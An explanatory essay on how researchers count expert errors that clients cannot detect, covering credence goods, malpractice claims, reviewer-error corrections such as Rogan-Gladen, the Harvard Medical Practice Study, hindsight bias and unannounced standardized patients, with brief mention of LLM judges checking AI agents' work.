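# Measuring expert errors that clients never see, in medicine, forensic science, auditing and AI agents

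## Why clients cannot see expert errors, and what any count of them needs

People pay doctors, forensic examiners and auditors for judgements they could not make themselves, so they usually cannot tell when a judgement is wrong. Researchers have therefore developed ways to count expert errors from outside, such as re-reading medical records or testing examiners on samples of known origin. The same problem now arises with AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision), because people give them work that has no answer key.

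In an invented but ordinary case, a woman goes to her general practitioner (GP) with a cough, a fever and an ache in her chest. The GP diagnoses bacterial pneumonia and prescribes an antibiotic. In fact she has a viral infection, which antibiotics do not treat, and it clears up by itself within two weeks. She finishes the tablets, feels better and credits the antibiotic. She does not go back, so her notes show a diagnosis, a treatment and no further trouble, and neither she nor the GP ever finds out that the diagnosis was wrong. Errors that do little harm are common. Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, counted 89 diagnostic errors in a sample of English GP consultations; 47 of them did only mild harm, mostly inconvenience, and 5 did none.

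Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), adding to an older classification by Phillip Nelson. Dulleck and Kerschbamer illustrate Nelson's categories in *The Economics of Credence Goods* with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. With a credence good, the customer learns at most whether the problem has gone away. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) that even if it has, the customer cannot tell whether the treatment was the right one or more than the problem required. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a patient whose surgeon removed a healthy appendix and who feels as well as if the operation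 had been necessary.

A client could pay a second expert to check the first. According to *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), Darby and Karni argued in 1973 that clients are discouraged from doing this because one expert can diagnose and treat more cheaply than two experts can do the jobs separately. They concluded that suppliers would keep over-prescribing even in competitive markets. There is some evidence that knowledge protects buyers. Chiu and Karni cite a 1993 study by Domenighetti, which found that the population of the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. However, doctors' families may differ in health as well as in knowledge.

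Most of this literature is about fraud, and it assumes an expert who knows the right answer and may conceal it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately set aside differences in experts' ability and the effort they put into diagnosis. The GP in the example is honest but mistaken, which makes the error harder to find because no one involved knows the correct answer. Experience may not reveal it either. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* notes that a misdiagnosed patient may never get the right diagnosis, and if another doctor does make it, the first may not find out. Dissatisfied patients often go elsewhere, according to *It is time to talk about people*, and the doctor may assume they were cured.

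### Complaints, lawsuits and satisfaction scores

Clients complain only when they suspect that something went wrong. The woman with the cough suspects nothing, and a patient harmed by an error may blame the illness. Clients may also complain when the expert made no error. A wisdom tooth that was sound at a check-up can start to hurt soon afterwards, and the patient may blame a competent dentist.

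Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) took a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984 and matched their records with the state's files of malpractice claims. Reviewers of the records identified 280 patients with an adverse event (harm from care rather than from the illness) that they attributed to negligence. Eight of the 280 had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the state, the share who filed was 1.53%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%.

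The researchers estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims statewide. That ratio of 7.6 to 1 overstates the share of negligent injuries that led to claims, because most of the claims in their sample concerned events that the reviewers did not class as negligent injuries. A count of claims therefore misses nearly all the errors and includes many cases that were not errors, and no simple multiplier can correct it. The reviewers' judgments are open to question because they had only the records, but they would have to be wrong on a huge scale to explain so large a gap between injuries and claims.

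Satisfaction scores have the same weakness, although the argument for this comes from the logic of credence goods, not from comparing scores with audited care. A patient can report how the visit felt and whether the symptoms went away. The woman with the cough would give her GP the top score. If unhappy patients leave without complaining, a survey of those who stay will miss some of the people with the most to report.

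### The four parts of a measurement

Counting such errors properly requires deciding which cases to sample, what to treat as the truth, whether the experts know they are being tested, and what rule to use for classifying a finding as an error. Two studies with very different designs show how each choice affects the count.

Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues randomly selected 100 adult consultations from each of 21 practices in North West England, spread over the year because people see their GP for different reasons in different seasons. Unlike a file of complaints, a random sample includes patients who suspect nothing. But the researchers included only patients who stayed with the practice for at least nine months after the consultation, to allow time for mistakes to come to light. This excluded patients who died or moved away sooner, and the researchers accept that the sample may under-represent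 the more harmful errors as a result.

The reference standard is whatever a study treats as the truth when judging the expert's answer. In the English study, it was the opinion of two trained GPs. They read each patient's notes from at least three months before the consultation to at least nine months after it, and judged whether the doctor had missed an opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis on the evidence available at the time. By this standard, the GP in the invented case would be cleared, because the notes contain nothing to contradict him. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a field experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues in which the correct answer was known in advance. One patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them (27.8%) recommended some. This standard is much firmer, but the experiment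 used only one patient.

Experts who know they are being tested may take more care than usual, which would make the measured error rate too low. Neither study ran this risk, because the English reviewers read the notes only after the consultations were over, and the Swiss dentists saw what looked like an ordinary patient.

The counting rule gets less attention than the other three parts, and it can move the answer as much as any of them. The English researchers published enough detail to apply several rules to the same set of consultations:

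| What counts as an error | Consultations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer, working alone, suspects a missed opportunity | 207 of 2,064 | 10.0% |
| Both reviewers, working alone, suspect one | 35 of 2,064 | 1.7% |
| Both agree, after discussion, that one was at least possible | 89 of 2,057 | 4.3% |
| The same 89, among consultations with any new diagnostic activity | 89 of 1,199 | 7.4% |
| Both agree, after discussion, that one was likely or certain | 32 of 2,057 | 1.6% |

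The headline figure is 4.3%, but the other figures reflect the data just as accurately. Anyone comparing two published error rates needs to know which row each one corresponds to and whether the researchers counted mistakes or only the resulting harm. The Swiss study counted every treatment recommendation as unnecessary and therefore as fraud, even if the dentist had honestly misread an X-ray.

### Correcting the count for the reviewers' own mistakes

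The first two rows of the table also show how fallible reviewers are. In 172 consultations, one experienced GP saw a possible missed diagnosis and the other, with the same notes, did not. The sensitivity of a method for finding errors is the share of real errors it catches, and its specificity is the share of correct work it leaves unflagged. A reviewer who catches 70 of 100 real errors has a sensitivity of 0.70, and one who flags 5 of 100 correct cases has a specificity of 0.95.

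The cases that reviewers flag are therefore a mixture, as the equation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) makes plain. Some are real errors that the reviewers caught and the rest are false alarms on correct work:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

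This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen developed it for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. The correction applies to anything that sorts cases imperfectly into two groups. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, language models that grade another system's work.

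Suppose that reviewers flag 12% of cases and that their sensitivity is 0.70. If their specificity is 0.95, the true error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 / 0.65, or 10.8%. If their specificity is 0.90, it is 0.02 / 0.60, or 3.3%. A difference of five points in how often reviewers pass correct work, which few readers of a study would notice, has cut the error rate by more than two thirds. Per thousand cases, with the same 120 flags each time, the possibilities run as follows:

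| Specificity | Real errors | Real errors flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 171 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 108 | 75 | 45 |
| 0.90 | 33 | 23 | 97 |
| 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

False alarms have such a large effect because errors are rare. If 33 cases in a thousand are wrong, each of the other 967 could produce a false alarm. A change of one percentage point in specificity therefore shifts the number of flags by about ten, while the same change in sensitivity shifts it by a third of a flag. Sensitivity has much less effect on the corrected rate. With specificity at 0.95, raising sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.80 only lowers the corrected rate from 12.7% to 9.3%.

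The raw flagged rate can also be close to the true rate by luck. With specificity at 0.95, the reviewers miss 32 errors and raise 45 false alarms. These nearly cancel, so the flagged rate is 12%, close to the true 10.8%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real example, in which an LLM judge checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but its overall rate was off by only four percentage points.

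In practice, exact values for sensitivity and specificity are very hard to obtain, according to the documentation of a statistical package from the Bristol Vaccine Centre. The usual method is to test the reviewers on a smaller set of cases, the calibration set, after establishing the right answer for each case by some better means. If reviewers pass 95 of 100 cases that are known to be sound, their specificity could plausibly be anything from about 0.89 to 0.98. Using those two values in the example puts the true error rate between 2% and 15%.

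Correcting a rate with a small calibration set can give an impossible result. When the catalogue study's researchers applied the correction to MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, they had only three labelled items for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. They kept the raw rates as their main result. A corrected rate is negative when reviewers flag fewer cases than the estimated false-alarm rate alone would produce, so at least one input must be off, if only by chance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). Any flagged rate under 3.2% would therefore give a negative result,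 and the researchers set such results to zero. They also recalculated every corrected rate 10,000 times, randomly redrawing the papers, the sensitivity and the specificity, so the published interval reflects uncertainty in all three.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small, and that the interval around the result can widen sharply. When the denominator is zero, reviewers flag good and bad work equally often, so their flags carry no information about the error rate.

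A checker can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect in the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch the judge reported no defects, and the researchers concluded that without independent human checks this result set no upper limit on the true defect rate. A checker that catches one in five errors on average may well miss some kinds of error every time.

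The whole correction assumes that reviewers perform as well on the cases under study as they did on the calibration set. With expert errors there is good reason to doubt this. Researchers tend to be able to establish the right answer when the mistake left a trace, such as a later scan or a second admission, and reviewers find such mistakes more easily than the kind the woman with the cough experienced. Sensitivity measured on traceable errors will then be too high for errors in general, and the corrected rate will be too low. Statisticians can also estimate sensitivity and specificity without a reference standard, from the agreement among several reviewers, but then they need assumptions about how often the reviewers make the same mistakes.

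## Errors, adverse events and preventable harm

The English GP study counted missed diagnoses whether or not they hurt anyone, but most of the best-known research on medical mistakes starts from injuries. The two counts can differ widely, because careless care often causes no injury and patients are sometimes injured even when their care was faultless.

*The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991) defined an error as a mistake in performance or thought. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) counted an injury from care as an adverse event only if it lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge, so a rash that faded by evening would not count. An adverse event is preventable if care of the accepted standard would have avoided it. It is negligent if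 the care fell below what an average doctor qualified to treat that patient would provide. A near miss is an error that someone caught before it could harm the patient. Some writers also use the term for errors that reach the patient but do no harm.

Five invented cases show how these terms divide things up. The drug reactions follow an example that Brennan and colleagues give.

| Case | Error | Adverse event | Preventable | Negligent |
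|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with no known allergy reacts to a properly prescribed antibiotic and stays three extra days | No | Yes | No | No |
| A doctor overlooks an allergy listed in the chart; the patient reacts and stays three extra days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A doctor overlooks the listed allergy; the pharmacist stops the order | Yes | No (near miss) | – | – |
| A doctor overlooks the listed allergy; the patient takes the drug and does not react | Yes | No | – | – |
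| A doctor putting a catheter into a large vein by the usual method punctures the lining of the lung; the patient stays three extra days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a careful doctor would not have slipped |

Three of the doctors made the same mistake, but a study that counts injuries would detect only one of the three. The catheter case shows the difference between preventable and negligent harm. Leape and colleagues point out that accepted standards of practice have to allow for some error, so an error is negligent only when it exceeds that allowance.

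The word "error" can mean a wrong answer or an avoidable mistake. Leape and colleagues describe a surgeon who sees every classic sign of appendicitis, operates and finds a healthy appendix. They class this as an error in diagnosis, although the surgeon did what good practice required. Researchers who count only avoidable mistakes would leave the case out.

### The Harvard Medical Practice Study

Both 1991 papers report on the Harvard Medical Practice Study, also the source of the 280 negligent injuries that Localio, Lawthers and Brennan compared with malpractice claims. Its researchers drew the 31,429 New York records from 51 randomly chosen hospitals to represent the 2.67 million patients discharged in the state in 1984. They took extra records from high-risk specialties such as neurosurgery and used weights to correct for the oversampling.

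Trained nurses and records analysts read 30,195 of the records against 18 screening criteria and flagged 7,817, about a quarter. Two physicians then independently read nearly all the flagged records. Each scored, on a six-point scale, how confident they were that medical care had caused an injury, and the case counted as an adverse event if the two scores averaged four or more. They judged negligence in the same way. If they disagreed about whether an adverse event had occurred, a supervising physician decided.

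The physicians found 1,278 adverse events, and the researchers used 1,133 of them. They left out injuries discovered only after the sampled stay, because they already counted injuries from earlier care that were discovered during it.

After weighting, 3.7% of patients had an adverse event (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 4.2%). Negligence accounted for 27.6% of these events, affecting 1.0% of all patients. More than half of the injured patients recovered within a month, but 13.6% of the adverse events led to death. Leape and colleagues report that the reviewers saw an error in 58% of the adverse events, about twice as many as they thought negligent. The US Institute of Medicine later extrapolated the study's results to 98,000 deaths a year nationwide (American Medical Association, 2004).

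The researchers checked the first stage by having supervisors screen 1% of the records again. The original screeners had caught 89% of the records that the supervisors would have passed to the physicians. This check could not reveal errors that nobody had recorded. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that records are probably a poor source of information on negligence that causes no injury, and that their figures therefore measure only the consequences of negligence, not its amount.

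### How far reviewers agree

To find out how much the results depended on who did the reviewing, a second team re-read the 318 flagged records from two hospitals. The two teams gave the same answer about adverse events in 89% of them. But most of the records contained no adverse event, so teams that were merely guessing would also have agreed much of the time. The kappa statistic allows for this:

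kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. One team found adverse events in 48 records and the other in 56. If they had picked those numbers of records at random, they would have agreed on 72.6% of records. They actually agreed on 89.3%, so kappa was (0.893 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.726), or 0.61. The teams agreed about negligence in 93% of records, but kappa was only 0.24. At least one team found negligence in 25 records, and both found it in only four.

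One team found 13 negligent injuries and the other found 16, which suggested to Brennan and colleagues that the overall rate was about right even if the teams disagreed on individual cases. But similar totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because two teams that raise false alarms equally often will get similar totals that are both too high.

Preventability is even harder to judge, because the reviewer has to imagine how the patient would have fared with better care. Reviewers usually choose from five answers, from "definitely" to "definitely not" preventable, or give a percentage. Researchers typically count a death as preventable if the reviewer thinks better care would more likely than not have prevented it. According to *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, the studies behind the Institute of Medicine's estimated death toll did not define preventable adverse events or formally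 test whether reviewers agreed about them.

For Hayward and Hofer's *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001), physicians reviewed 111 deaths at seven US Veterans Affairs hospitals, with a dozen or more reviewing some of the deaths. The reviewers thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and would probably or definitely have prevented 6%, according to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*. After allowing for disagreement among reviewers and for how long the patients would otherwise have lived, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months or more in good health with optimal care, according to HospiMedica's *Researchers Find Medical Error Deaths Overestimated*.

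Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reanalysed the same 111 deaths and found that only 23% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the cases. The rest came from some reviewers being generally harsher than others and from inconsistency between one review and the next. At about that level of reliability, a hospital would need 12 independent reviews of a death to judge it dependably. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, found even less consistency among reviewers of 480 deaths in Ottawa, with a figure of 14%.

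Such disagreement pushes the count upwards, because preventable deaths are rare and a mistaken rating above 50% counts a death as preventable when it was not. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) calculated that taking the majority view of three reviewers can overstate the rate of preventable deaths by 50 to 100%. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues statistically removed the reviewers' inconsistency, less than 1% of deaths remained probably or definitely preventable in both the US sample and a British one.

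Excluding patients who would have died soon anyway changes what researchers are counting, and it can remove a large share of the cases. In *Preventable deaths due to problems in care in English acute hospitals*, reviewers judged that 5.2% of deaths had at least an even chance of having been preventable, and 60% of those were of frail, elderly patients whom they expected to live less than a year. Whether to count a death that came a few weeks early is a question of values, so adding more reviewers would not settle it.

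The estimate also depends on the 50% threshold. The US reviewers' percentages averaged 12.4%, which, taken at face value, would mean that better care would have saved about one in eight of these patients, even though almost no single death was more likely than not to have been preventable. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn against reading the percentages this way, because nothing shows that a rating of 40% corresponds to a real chance of 40%. The same objection applies to the figure of less than 1%. Manaseki-Holland's team would rather have reviewers rate how good the care was, which gives no death toll but allows comparisons between hospitals and over time.

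A rebuttal to Hayward and Hofer in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) noted that their 6% was close to the Harvard study's 8%. It also argued that publicity about medical error had probably given some of the later reviewers an unconscious wish to find less of it. That may be true, but the two unadjusted figures could be close because they share the same upward bias.

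### Knowing how the case ended

Reviewers of records usually know what happened to the patient, which can bias their judgment of the care. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that someone should have seen it coming. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people rated the thinking behind the same decision as better when it had turned out well, although those asked said outcomes should not affect their ratings.

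Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether this happens to experts reviewing their own specialty. They collected 21 cases in which an anesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 practising anesthesiologists to judge the care. According to a summary of the study, the anesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was permanent. The emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, describes a later test with three cases. Clinicians rated the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day. A headache case produced a similar effect, but a chest pain case did not. Senior clinicians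 were just as susceptible as junior ones.

These experiments cast doubt on the Harvard finding that physicians attributed 22% of the injuries that healed within a month to negligence, but 51% of the deaths. Worse care may well cause more serious harm. But reviewers who react as Caplan's did would produce some of that difference even if the care had been equally good, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

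When the patient does well, the bias works in the other direction. A reviewer who knows that the woman with the cough recovered has less reason to question the antibiotic. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends hiding the outcome from anyone classifying diagnostic mistakes. Reviewers can judge a decision without knowing the outcome, but they need to know about an injury to say whether care caused it, so a study of both questions would need different reviewers for each.

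### One set of records, seven rates

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records and someone knows everything that happened to each patient. In 883 cases nothing went wrong. In 80, staff made an error that did no harm; colleagues caught 20 of these errors and the other 60 reached the patient. The remaining 37 patients had adverse events. Of these events, 21 were preventable, including 10 caused by negligence. Five of the 37 patients died. Better care would have prevented three of the deaths, but only one of those three patients would then have lived another three months.

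| What the researchers count | Records | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of any kind | 101 | 10.1% |
| Errors that reached the patient | 81 | 8.1% |
| Adverse events | 37 | 3.7% |
| Preventable adverse events | 21 | 2.1% |
| Negligent adverse events | 10 | 1.0% |
| Preventable deaths | 3 | 0.3% |
| Preventable deaths of patients who would have lived three months | 1 | 0.1% |

The hospital's error rate is therefore one in ten or one in a thousand, depending on the definition, even with perfect reviewers. The rates of adverse events and negligence follow the Harvard proportions. The figure of 80 harmless errors is invented, because the Harvard records could not show how many there were.

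One reason to count errors is that they are more common than preventable deaths, so improvement is easier to detect. If this hospital halved its errors, the count would drop from 101 to about 50, which managers would notice within one batch of records. Preventable deaths would drop from three to one or two, which could easily be chance. Counting harmless errors also reveals risks, since the next patient with an overlooked allergy may react. And a count of harm depends heavily on how dangerous the work is. In the Harvard study, 16.1% of vascular surgery patients had adverse events and 0.6% of newborns did, yet the share due to negligence did not differ significantly between specialties. Kobewka and colleagues conclude that hospitals would learn more from counting things like medication errors and hospital-acquired infections than from trying to count preventable deaths.

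One reason to measure injuries is that they are what patients suffer, and many involve no error. Leape and colleagues recall that early heart surgery had complications no one then knew how to avoid, which became much rarer once research had found their causes. A hospital that recorded only errors would have had no reason to investigate them. Injuries are also easier to find, and reviewers agree on them more (kappa was 0.61 for adverse events and 0.24 for negligence). Trigger tools, which are lists of clues that point reviewers to possible harm, rely on this.

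However, a count of harm alone cannot show how often experts are wrong. In the invented hospital, 21 of the 101 errors injured someone. A researcher who had found only those 21 would need to know what proportion of errors cause injury to calculate the total, and medical records seldom show this.

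## Unannounced standardized patients and the gap between knowing and doing

The Swiss researchers who sent one patient to 180 dentists knew in advance what each dentist ought to recommend. Other researchers train people to act out the same scripted illness for each clinician, and send these "standardized patients" to clinics without telling the staff who they are. Medical schools in rich countries use standardized patients openly to teach and examine students. Unannounced visits show what clinicians do on an ordinary working day.

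Much of this work comes from poorer countries, where reviewing records is often impossible. In India, many records were missing or had never existed, according to *Simulated patients and their reality*.

### From script to score

Researchers start with an illness for which doctors agree on the right response. *Quality and Accountability in Healthcare Delivery* (Das, Holla and colleagues, 2015) used three such illnesses to study rural clinics in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh: unstable angina (chest pain that warns of a possible heart attack) in a 45-year-old man, asthma in a 25-year-old, and dysentery in a child whose father comes to the clinic alone. Each opening complaint fitted several illnesses, but the right questions would narrow them to one. The researchers also avoided illnesses that might lead a clinician to put the actor at risk, such as by taking blood with an unsterilized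 needle.

The script fixes the actor's opening sentence and answers to likely questions. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (Sylvia, Xue and colleagues, 2017), actors complained of a fever and a cough that was not getting better. They revealed only if asked that the cough had lasted two to three weeks and that they had night sweats and weight loss, which together should raise a suspicion of tuberculosis (TB). Some researchers also hide a problem in the patient's life for the doctor to discover. A stranger in a village needs a reason to be there, so the actors in Madhya Pradesh said they were travelling for work or visiting relatives. That story was believable only where there was a paved road, so the researchers dropped villages without one.

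For *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* (2022), Meng, Wang and colleagues looked for volunteers in Sichuan who spoke the local dialect, had a background that suited the patient they would play, and had no friends or relatives in the clinics. A physical examination ruled out people whose own symptoms might mislead a doctor. The ten they chose trained for two weeks, first learning the script, then rehearsing indoors and finally practising in the field.

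Asking for consent is difficult because clinicians who know which day an actor is coming will be careful that day. Sylvia and colleagues asked clinicians to agree to a visit "at some point in the next six months", and two university ethics boards approved this. Visits to villages and townships began about five weeks later. The actors also learned how to avoid invasive tests.

At the end of the visit, the actor pays the usual fee and keeps any medicines. In Madhya Pradesh, researchers met each actor within an hour and used a structured questionnaire to record the clinician's questions, examinations, diagnosis and treatment. The Chinese actors also carried hidden recorders so the team could check the actors' memory.

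Scoring the visits takes judgement, even though the actors follow a fixed script. Das and colleagues scored the share of essential questions and examinations that the clinician completed, the diagnosis, and each medicine. Their medical advisers could not agree on which medicines were harmful. Some thought antibiotics for angina were unnecessary, while others counted them as harmful because they encourage resistant bacteria, so the team put unnecessary and harmful medicines in one category. Referrals were also hard to score. Sending a heart patient to hospital may be the best thing a village clinic can do, but staff covering for an absent doctor sometimes sent actors elsewhere without asking them anything. The main analysis gave no credit for referrals, but the results held up when the researchers counted every referral as correct.

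Researchers can ask the clinicians afterwards whether they suspected that any patient was an actor. Of 243 Chinese village and township doctors, nine (4%) said they had, and only six of them described a person who matched the actor. Some may have become suspicious only because the actor never returned with test results, in which case the suspicion could not have affected the visit. In an earlier pilot in Delhi, very few doctors spotted the actors even though they knew that one would come within the month.

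### What an actor can and cannot show

Using unannounced standardized patients removes three problems that affect other ways of measuring care. Very sick patients may seek out better-trained doctors and make their results look worse, but in these studies every clinician sees the same case. The researchers know the true illness, at least as the script defines it, and the clinicians do not know they are being tested.

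Actors cannot fake a broken leg or a pregnancy, and it would be unethical to have them portray illnesses that might lead to an operation or a hospital stay. According to *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019), researchers have validated the method only for single visits, which excludes most care of long-term illness. For childhood illnesses, an adult usually describes a child who is at home, though researchers have sometimes sent real children, with extra precautions. In Madhya Pradesh, so many clinicians asked to see the child with dysentery that the researchers left this case out when they scored diagnosis and treatment.

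These limits can bias the error rate in either direction. Real patients often describe their symptoms confusingly, so a doctor who does well with a clear script may do worse with them. But a careful doctor might also plan to reconsider if the cough persists. In rural China, 11% of clinicians asked the actor to come back, and the actors never did, because a second visit would have made detection more likely.

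### The same doctors in two clinics

The first study of this kind with a large, representative sample of Indian clinicians appeared in 2012. According to Kwan and colleagues, it found no link between quality of care and things inspectors can easily count, such as backup generators and trained staff.

In Madhya Pradesh, actors made over 1,100 visits. Clinicians in public clinics spent an average of 2.4 minutes on each consultation, completed 16% of the checklist, and gave a correct diagnosis in 4% of visits. Private providers, most of whom had no medical qualifications, spent 1.5 minutes longer with the actor and completed about seven percentage points more of the checklist. Their treatment was no more likely to be correct, probably because they knew less about which questions mattered.

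The working paper reports a correct treatment rate in public clinics of 21% in its results and 27% in its introduction. Even the 21% includes visits in which the clinician added medicines that the patient did not need. Only 2.6% of visits ended with the correct treatment and nothing else. Using the 21% figure, the error rate is 79% if needless medicines don't count as errors and 97% if they do.

The researchers then sent actors to qualified public doctors who also ran private practices, and the actors saw 69 of these doctors in both places. The doctors spent about a minute and a half with the actor in their public clinics and completed 18% of the checklist. They spent twice as long in their private practices and completed 50% more checklist items, and the share of visits with a correct treatment rose from 38% to 52%. Their knowledge was the same in both places, and the difference remained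 after the researchers adjusted for equipment and patient numbers.

A doctor's error rate therefore depends on the job in which it is measured. A researcher who had tested these doctors only in their private practices would have considerably overestimated the care they gave public patients. The true difference between the two settings may be larger still. Public doctors were often absent, so actors completed 75% of the planned public visits, compared with 93% of the private ones, and doctors who miss more days may also give worse care when present.

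### Asking doctors what they would do

A cheaper way to test doctors is to ask them to handle a hypothetical case, called a vignette. Typically one researcher openly plays the patient while another takes notes. The doctor knows it is a test and has reason to try hard, so the result is closer to a measure of knowledge than of everyday care. The know-do gap is the difference between what clinicians say they would do in a vignette and what they do when an unannounced standardized patient presents the same case.

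In Delhi the gap was very large. Daniels, Kwan and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, report that clinicians chose a chest X-ray or a sputum test 62 percentage points more often in the vignette than with the actor. The sample was small, at 69 clinicians. Gaps in larger studies vary widely:

| Place and task | Correct in the vignette | Correct with the actor |
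|---|---|---|
| Rural China, suspected TB: X-ray, sputum test or referral | 81% | 36% |
| Sichuan townships, diabetes: diagnosis | 48.2% | 2.1% |
| Sichuan villages, diabetes: diagnosis | 28.2% | 6.8% |
| Sichuan townships, angina: diagnosis | 23.8% | 25.5% |
| Sichuan villages, angina: diagnosis | 14.7% | 12.8% |
| Rural India, dehydrated child: rehydration salts | 72% | 17% |
| Karnataka and Bihar, child with viral diarrhoea: no antibiotic | 50% | 30% |

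The rural Indian figures for dehydration come from a study cited in *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*. Kwan and colleagues also cite research showing a gap for childhood diarrhoea and pneumonia in rural India. The last row comes from a 2025 *Science Advances* study by researchers at the University of Southern California and Duke University, which covered 2,282 private providers, including pharmacists and people with no medical training. South First's *Why do Indian doctors keep prescribing antibiotics when they know they shouldn’t?* (2025) describes the experiments in detail.

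In vignettes, about one in five rural Chinese doctors mismanaged suspected TB, but the true figure in practice was nearer two in three. For angina in the Sichuan townships, however, vignettes and actors posing as patients gave almost the same result, because doctors seldom recognised the illness in either case. A poor vignette score can show that a clinician lacks the knowledge to treat someone correctly, but a good score is much weaker evidence that patients receive correct care.

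Similar scores can also hide a lot of movement in both directions. In the antibiotic study, half of the providers said in the vignette that they would not prescribe an antibiotic, but 62% of those did so when an actor came as a patient, according to CIDRAP's *Study highlights gaps between antibiotic knowledge, appropriate prescribing*. Since 70% of all providers prescribed one, about 78% of the other half must have done so. Roughly 31% of all providers therefore knew the right answer and did not act on it, while 11% did better than they had said they would. The difference in the table is only 20 points because the second group partly offsets the first.

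By the same arithmetic, training alone would achieve little. If the providers who gave the wrong answer learned the right one and then behaved like those who already knew it, 62% of them would still prescribe an antibiotic, down from 78%, and overall prescribing would fall by about eight percentage points. The researchers estimated a fall of six points, compared with 30 if the providers who already knew the right answer had acted on it.

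### Why clinicians do less than they know

The evidence is mostly against overwork as an explanation for this gap. When actors arrived at Chinese village clinics, an average of 0.52 patients were waiting. *The Market for Healthcare in Low Income Countries* (Banerjee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) combines more than 5,000 actor visits, most of them to private clinics in India. The researchers followed some providers for a whole day and found that they were in their clinics for four to eight hours but spent less than one hour seeing patients. In Nairobi, staff at crowded clinics asked actors fewer questions, but Kwan and colleagues found that a given clinic did no worse on its busy days than on its quiet ones. The time of day may matter more. Researchers in Mumbai randomly assigned actors to morning or evening visits and found that clinicians managed suspected TB worse in the evening.

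Equipment explains part of the gap. Chinese township centres with an X-ray machine and someone to run it managed 46% of the actors correctly, compared with 28% at the other centres. The other centres could have referred the actors to a hospital, but most did not.

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable decisions. Most people with a cough and fever do not have TB, so a doctor might try an ordinary antibiotic first and order tests if it fails. Sylvia and colleagues acknowledge that this could suit the patient, who avoids an anxious wait for results, even though patients who do have TB infect others for longer. If so, the doctor has a different goal from the guideline's, and the study counts that as a mistake. This cannot explain all the errors, because doctors treated the same script in very different ways, and some gave steroids, which can make a hidden TB infection worse.

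Financial incentives can have a large effect on prescribing. In Beijing, hospitals paid doctors a share of medicine sales. Kwan and colleagues describe an experiment there by Currie and others in which actors presented a viral sore throat. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85% of visits, but in only 14% when the actor said they would buy any medicine elsewhere. In a similar test in Karnataka and Bihar, actors told some providers that they wanted only a recommendation and would not buy anything, but this had no significant effect on how often providers recommended antibiotics. Giving providers free rehydration salts did not help either.

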